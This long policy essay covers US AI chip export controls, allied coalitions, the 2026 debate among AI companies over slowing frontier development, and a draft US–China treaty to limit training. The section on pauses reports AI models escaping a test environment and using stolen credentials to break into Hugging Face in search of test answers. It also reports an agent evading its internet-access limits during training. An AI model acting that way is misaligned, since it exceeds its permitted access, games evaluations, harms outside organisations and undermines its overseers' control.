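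Malaysia has less money and more Chinese tenants. In July 2025 it began to require permits for the export or transit of American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It has also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026), an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the organisation has grown from 29 members to 37, including Indonesia, Brazil, Vietnam and Russia. A government in this position does best by satisfying Washington just enough to keep receiving chips without losing its Chinese customers.

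### Washington's reversals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have rationed chips worldwide. The rule let eighteen close allies buy almost freely and barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes from buying any. It set national limits for the rest, which for most countries were equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries with limits. An approved company from one of these countries could obtain more than six times its country's ordinary limit.

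The rule addressed smuggling and rented computing, but it treated Poland, a NATO ally, as a potential source of leaks. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, though other licensing requirements stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau also warned about data centres that train AI for Chinese companies, but announced no replacement for the rule.

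The H20's export status changed even faster. American rules score a chip by its total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions on such chips began. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

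In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose score of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20. The government would take 25 per cent. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Under the rule, sales to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, delay American orders or divert factory capacity, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

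On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that those companies were probably many years behind. Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and the companies also have reason to doubt that American chips will stay available, because Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. A buyer who expects another reversal will not plan a data centre around American chips, even while they are legal.

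Advocates of these sales argue that if China buys American chips, it will remain dependent on them and give Huawei less business. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, rejected this argument in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He argued that China would buy foreign technology only until it could replace it. Weak demand for the H200 supports this view, but it also means that permitting the sales has so far strengthened China less than he feared.

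The reversals also make it harder for Washington to ask allies for more controls. It could reasonably argue for allowing chip sales to China but banning sales of lithography machines, since a machine lets China make millions of chips. But it would then be asking ASML, a Dutch company, to give up sales while letting Nvidia, an American one, keep selling.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

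In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to make its members' supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. Its founding partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and it had 26 signatories by November 2026. The European Commission says the group's declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

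On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and does not name China. Tseng reports in The Epoch Times that it defines sensitive technologies as those that, if acquired illicitly, would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings", but VOA (2026) reports that Beijing stayed in contact with Washington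 about a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for that week.

The list of signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, the two places whose firms China can least easily replace.

The Dutch absence may be only a matter of timing. The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in 2025 but waited until 23 June 2026 to join, on the same day as the European Commission, because it wanted to move with its European partners. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text a week after the others. It is unclear whether they have.

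The Netherlands and the United States would still disagree over ASML even if the Dutch joined Pax Silica. When the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to join, his main purpose was to lobby against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that joining would show Congress it was a reliable partner whose existing restrictions were enough. *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (IO+, 2026) reports that by early December Congress was adding the bill to the annual defence act over Dutch and French opposition. That week ASML and seven other European companies launched a coalition to reduce Europe's technological dependence on the United States and China.

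Taiwan attended the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 without being a signatory, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (*台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026). The US State Department praised Taiwan's manufacturing and its close cooperation on supply chains. Neither government seems to have given a public reason for Taiwan's absence from the November list, but the most likely reason is its diplomatic position. Most of the signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Trump was due to meet Xi four days after the signing. *Taiwan's Fate* (Pashya, 2026) describes Taiwan's government as unable to set its own foreign policy agenda under Chinese military pressure.

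Taiwan has no formal say in a group whose plans depend on its factories. The practical loss is small for now, because Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025 and American law already covers TSMC. But Taiwan's restraint depends only on its relationship with Washington.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The day after the signing, the Commerce Department released a rule on rented computing, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, in a single centre or across several linked ones. The rule also covers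 chips already installed if the owner later starts serving such a customer.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit is tight, but that many chips would still be useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months to train the model it released in December 2024, and 750 chips of the same speed could have done the work in about five months. A company could apparently also rent chips below the limit at several unconnected sites, which would make it awkward to train a large model but would be adequate for running one. The rule exempts the systems that retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

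Enforcement depends on the data centres, which must find out who ultimately owns their customers. A supplier must treat a refusal to share this information as a warning sign. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department says it may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Such restrictions would resemble the penalties on outsiders that held the Montreal Protocol together, except that one government would decide which countries to penalise.

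The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt if they report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian operator may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor nearby does not, and the Malaysian company could fairly suspect that the rule protects American business as well as American security.

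Signing the San Francisco Declaration evidently did not exempt countries from the new restrictions, which applied to three of the nine partners that had just signed it. Singapore was on the list of five. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, covers the other two, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Shipments to the UAE need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status that makes it easier for designers in Taiwan and many allied countries to have chips made abroad, so they face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them individually. Taiwan got better terms than Israel on this point even though it had not signed the declaration.

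The new rule repealed the diffusion rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier, but pursued one of the old rule's main aims by narrower means. It came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Bessent had also publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down the disagreement. Allies trying to predict American policy have to follow these disputes as well as the published rules.

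### Whether the controls slowed China

The case that they did rests mainly on the number and quality of chips. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He also cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi admitted that China lacked key core technologies. Chhabra's employer competes with Chinese AI companies, and the hundredfold figure looks too high. A hundred times Huawei's maximum of 200,000 would be 20 million chips a year, but Nvidia reported shipping about six million of its newest type in the year to October 2025. Still, a gap of twenty or thirty times is very large, especially when the American chips are also better. DeepSeek's founder, who had no reason to praise American policy, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the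 ban on advanced chips was.

The effect on AI models is less clear. The Cairo Review essay cites DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as proof that Chinese firms could build advanced systems despite the controls. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, which China could buy legally until October 2023, so its success is as much evidence of a badly drawn rule as of the limits of export controls. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, which reduces the computing they need. Chip controls cannot prevent this.

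The controls also strengthened China's push to build its own chip industry, which Beijing had been subsidising since well before 2022, by changing what private companies wanted to buy. A Chinese data centre that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to try Huawei, and a Chinese factory that could buy American tools had little reason to help a local supplier fix its faults. After 2022 both had to. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Spending that once went to Nvidia now pays for Chinese engineers to improve their own products.

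Both effects are probably real, but they work at different speeds. China felt the loss of chips within a year or two, while a domestic replacement for EUV may take it a decade or more. The controls are therefore most valuable if the decisive years in AI come soon, and the Chinese industry they are helping to create becomes a greater concern the longer the contest lasts. The on-and-off licensing of the H20 and H200 is hard to defend in either case, since it offered China chips in the short run without removing its reason to replace them.

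### Restraining a rival that has not agreed

Unlike the signatories of the naval treaty, China has accepted no limits, so it has no reason to let anyone inspect its data centres. It can also retaliate, because it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

As in a price-fixing cartel, the members' restraint raises the profit for anyone who does sell to China. Smugglers earn that profit now, and an ally that resumed sales could too. The restrictions help only while China cannot make the goods itself, so each year of Chinese progress makes an ally's lost sales harder to justify at home.

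Even if the chip controls succeeded, they would not by themselves make anyone build AI more cautiously. They would widen the American lead, which American companies could use to work on safety or to go faster. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls have blocked the cooperation with China that any worldwide safety rules would need. That seems overstated, since Washington and Beijing held talks on AI risks in 2026, in the same week that the new chip rule came out.

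Governments can also bargain with their controls on a rival. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. After Trump and Xi met, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its new controls for a year. American manufacturers kept their supply of metals, and neither government gave up any AI development in the deal.

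## Attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

The chip controls restrain China's developers. In 2026 some of America's leading AI companies also discussed restraining themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training. By early December, no two companies and no two governments had announced a joint limit on the speed of development.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if it had to stop alone. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It was in the position of a single state in the ten-state example, which gives up 10 to gain 3.

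### The July letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow.

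The signatories agreed that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they agreed much less about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the arrangements before the government stepped in.

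### Pauses after the break-ins

The letter came soon after a serious accident. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies had largely resumed this work by September, after strengthening their safeguards. Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training,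 and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood of mid-August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because there was no formal agreement to slow down. Each company had stopped to repair its own systems without any promise from its rivals in return, and each decided for itself when to start again.

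### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now.

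Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest AI companies within nine hours. But three days after the essay appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had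 delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Anthropic kept its promise at least in part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

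Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought much more control over what outside reviewers could publish, and they still choose the reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the promise of employee-like access has not "entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The arrangement is still an advance in verification, because six people with access to a company's internal systems have a fair chance of noticing a large training run that the company has promised not to start. But Anthropic has so far promised very little that would need such checking.

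### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's first deliberate delay came at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, is the longest and most expensive stage of building it.

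Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying pre-training of its next AI model by at least six weeks so that it has time to protect the model against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. If the improvements are not good enough by January, it will wait longer. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay, and that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

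Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use that model for safety work but not to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

The wait is meant to give people time to study each new model before it helps to build another. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The following generations would take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so that however many there were, they would all arrive within a year of the start. If each new model had to wait 90 days before it could help, there could be at most about four generations a year. Researchers could go on using older models during the wait, so it would slow the process without stopping it.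 The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow up to 26 generations a year.

Neither measure stopped Anthropic from selling new products. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that further frontier releases are on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

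In February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone, yet in November it was slowing down alone. The two decisions are compatible because a company that chooses a short delay can end it whenever a competitor gets too far ahead, whereas the old pledge would have bound Anthropic for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

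OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The figure depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that companies calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, so nobody can yet use it to compare different companies' models. According to the same article, OpenAI proposed no role for government and no penalty for companies that break the limits.

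OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company in this position may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but may not stay slowed down for long.

If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A court would have reason to be suspicious. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down would suit the companies' finances, since each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the companies would gain from restraint even if it did nothing for safety. As in the price-fixing cartels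 where the theory of coalitions began, a company that stayed out could still gain more, in this case by selling better models.

A law would remove this legal risk and bind companies that had not volunteered. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train or use a frontier model, outside audits, and an authority that can block models that lack adequate safeguards. He would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier and let a regulator define that group. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold these powers.

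### Washington and Beijing

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that his reason depended on China's behaviour, so Chinese agreement might change his mind. But China might be only his most convenient reason, and he might still oppose a pause if China agreed to one.

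The administration had been delaying American models since June. Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI put off the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The Center for American Progress calls this a secret licensing system. The government bases the system on an unpublished framework that it describes as voluntary. The system controls which models reach customers, but a company can keep training a model or using it internally while it waits.

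China also rejected a slowdown, though it was willing to discuss particular dangers. Before the September talks, its state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions in a post. The two governments would have to separate real security threats from technological competition, and the United States would first have to show that any rules worked on its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by US states and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems generous, since the investigations were still open and the audits were more than a year away.

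When Xi Jinping visited the United States in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could be very useful if one country needed to warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They promised to strengthen their internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

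Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. The understanding extends the idea, agreed by Xi and President Biden in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. It covers military uses of AI, and Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition to build AI. The San Francisco Declaration likewise puts no limit on its signatories' AI development.

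| Measure | Legally binding? | Who can check it? | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August and September pauses | No | Mainly OpenAI itself | Weeks of lost training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | Probably METR's team | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | No | Probably METR's team | Up to two weeks for each frontier model |
| White House accord | No | Evaluators, within the access companies allow | None directly |
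| US vetting of new models | Yes, where officials use export controls | US officials, under unpublished rules | Delays release but not training |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | None directly |
| US–China incident channel | No | Each side relies on the other's reports | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | No published text | No known method | None |

Every measure that slowed training was voluntary, and the company that adopted it could end it. The legal requirements affect what companies release or disclose.

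### How much room outsiders have

A company that slows down first loses ground to its American competitors. In the November essay, as Freedom Bunker reports, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but none appears to have announced a training delay like Anthropic's. Nvidia also signed, although it would get fewer chip orders if there were fewer new models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

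No Chinese developer signed the accord. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate is also a rough guide to how far behind open-weight models are, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones. But it is one executive's judgement, and the gap probably varies by task.

On his figures, a six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of the American lead if Chinese developers keep going at the same speed. A legal waiting period could use up more. If a company trained two frontier models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days each time, it would fall another four to six months behind its own schedule every year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last 12 to 18 months, and a twelve-month lead two to three years. The actual loss should be smaller, because the company could do other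 work while it waited.

Chinese developers might also slow down when American ones do, to the extent that they train their models on the outputs of American ones. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, mainly because he doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. If Chinese companies are mostly following, the United States can slow down for longer than the gap in months suggests and still keep its lead, but not if they can advance just as fast without American models to learn from.

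American policy currently gives these outsiders an advantage. The government's vetting framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so an American company may have to wait for approval while its customers download a Chinese competitor. The White House considered acting against these models but held back after American technology companies objected, since many of them use the models. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, restricted trade with outsiders so that their own firms would not lose business to them. Open weights are also harder to restrict than refrigerators, because anyone can easily copy them once they are released.

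Amodei proposes keeping tight controls on chips while American companies slow down, so that their lead shrinks less quickly. These two aims conflict, because Beijing already sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its development and is unlikely to accept American assurances that a slowdown is about safety while Washington tightens the controls.

### Whether a slowdown could last

Many experts doubt that companies will hold back for long without a common rule. Those Nolan interviewed said that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore wanted a government-backed arrangement that could check every developer and restrain them all at once. Amodei himself argues that voluntary action is not enough, and his chances of getting a law may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic's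 new shareholders could make restraint harder. The company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November. Its shares rose on the day it announced the delay, but investors have not yet had to accept a long one.

Others think a limited agreement with China is possible even though a general slowdown is not. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers neither to expect a slowdown from the two leaders nor to rule one out.

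The Center for American Progress argues that China has a self-interested reason to want American AI developers to be careful. An AI system out of control could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably thinks that such a system is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry. The think tank proposes that the two governments begin with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat and set up a working group on pacing. It also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. The United States could publish its research even if China did not, because Chinese developers who used it would make safer models, including the open-weight ones that Americans download.

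## Designs for a US-China agreement to slow AI

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. Two groups have described such a limit in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years.

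### Limits on training and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI, proposes a coalition run by an executive council. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten the agreement's limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

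The draft agreement limits the amount of arithmetic used to train AI systems. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what the systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models above the limit, of which there were 50 to 100 in mid-2025, but could not train them much further.

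To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site. Companies would still own their chips. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to check that operators had described them truthfully. Slow cables between chips would also make training harder, because current methods need much faster connections for training than for running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would also monitor chip factories to ensure that new chips went straight to declared sites.

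Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. The drafters think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their figures for chip speed, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the banned level in 12 days, and 100 in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to find sites of the sizes that the drafters are least confident of finding. A single run that reached the limit should not be disastrous, since the drafters set it below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous.

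The draft is also somewhat dated. It mostly leaves people free to run existing models, because in August 2025 the drafters saw no sign that those models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that if models that could do so appeared, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which is harder and more intrusive. According to Amodei's account of September 2026, such models had begun to appear.

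### A ban on research

Limits on computing would stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no permission under the agreement, could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Eventually home computers would be enough to train such a model. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

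The draft bans research into better AI chips, more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, and ways of spreading training across scattered computers. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

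### Joining, punishment and leaving

The main incentive to join is access to AI chips. Members could make, buy and use them under supervision, and the coalition would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. The US and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to members, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily sign a treaty with China. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which it is not a party.

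Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a dangerous project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether the offender was a member or an outsider. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

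These arrangements are much weaker against the two founders. A surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous consent, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. A veto would arouse suspicion, and the draft lets a member act on credible evidence without waiting for a vote. But bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war far worse than anything Iran could threaten. If either founder cheated, the other's most believable response would be to resume its own AI development.

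A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and afterwards the others could still attack any project aimed at superintelligence. A government that had tired of the treaty might accept these terms. One that wanted to build superintelligence would need the chips, so it would do better to cheat in secret, or to give notice and refuse to surrender them. The Washington naval treaty's notice period was shorter than the time needed to build a battleship, but twelve months would protect the other members only if nobody could turn existing data centres into a decisive advantage within that time.

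The drafters mention stronger options that they left out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, or the main data centres could be in third countries, which could seize them. A state that left the agreement would lose more under any of these options, but each would also give a rival or the host country power over a state's computing while it was still obeying the rules.

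The drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under one. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals.

### What outsiders could do

In a separate article, MIRI considers how states outside the agreement could undermine it. A member could secretly move banned research to a non-member's territory. Researchers could emigrate, and because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful might make a large difference. Firms in non-member states wouldn't face inspections and could undercut firms in states that joined, so firms would press their governments not to join. Non-members could also keep improving algorithms and chips until they no longer needed the large clusters the coalition monitors.

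MIRI proposes a remedy for each problem. Members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for non-members to recruit. Members could also refuse to import AI services from non-members, a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's, but this would do little to deter a government that wanted AI for its own army.

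The coalition must also monitor every country outside it, which is most expensive when the coalition is small. Each country that joins reduces the number of outsiders to monitor and can help pay for monitoring the rest. MIRI expects the United States and China to bear most of this cost at first, so that smaller countries can join cheaply later.

MIRI concludes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". But it considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join, and it wants at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191. On these terms, only states that could not build superintelligence could safely stay out.

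A pact between the United States and China alone would not be enough. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition could gain time by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. That would require cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as well as the countries that host large data centres.

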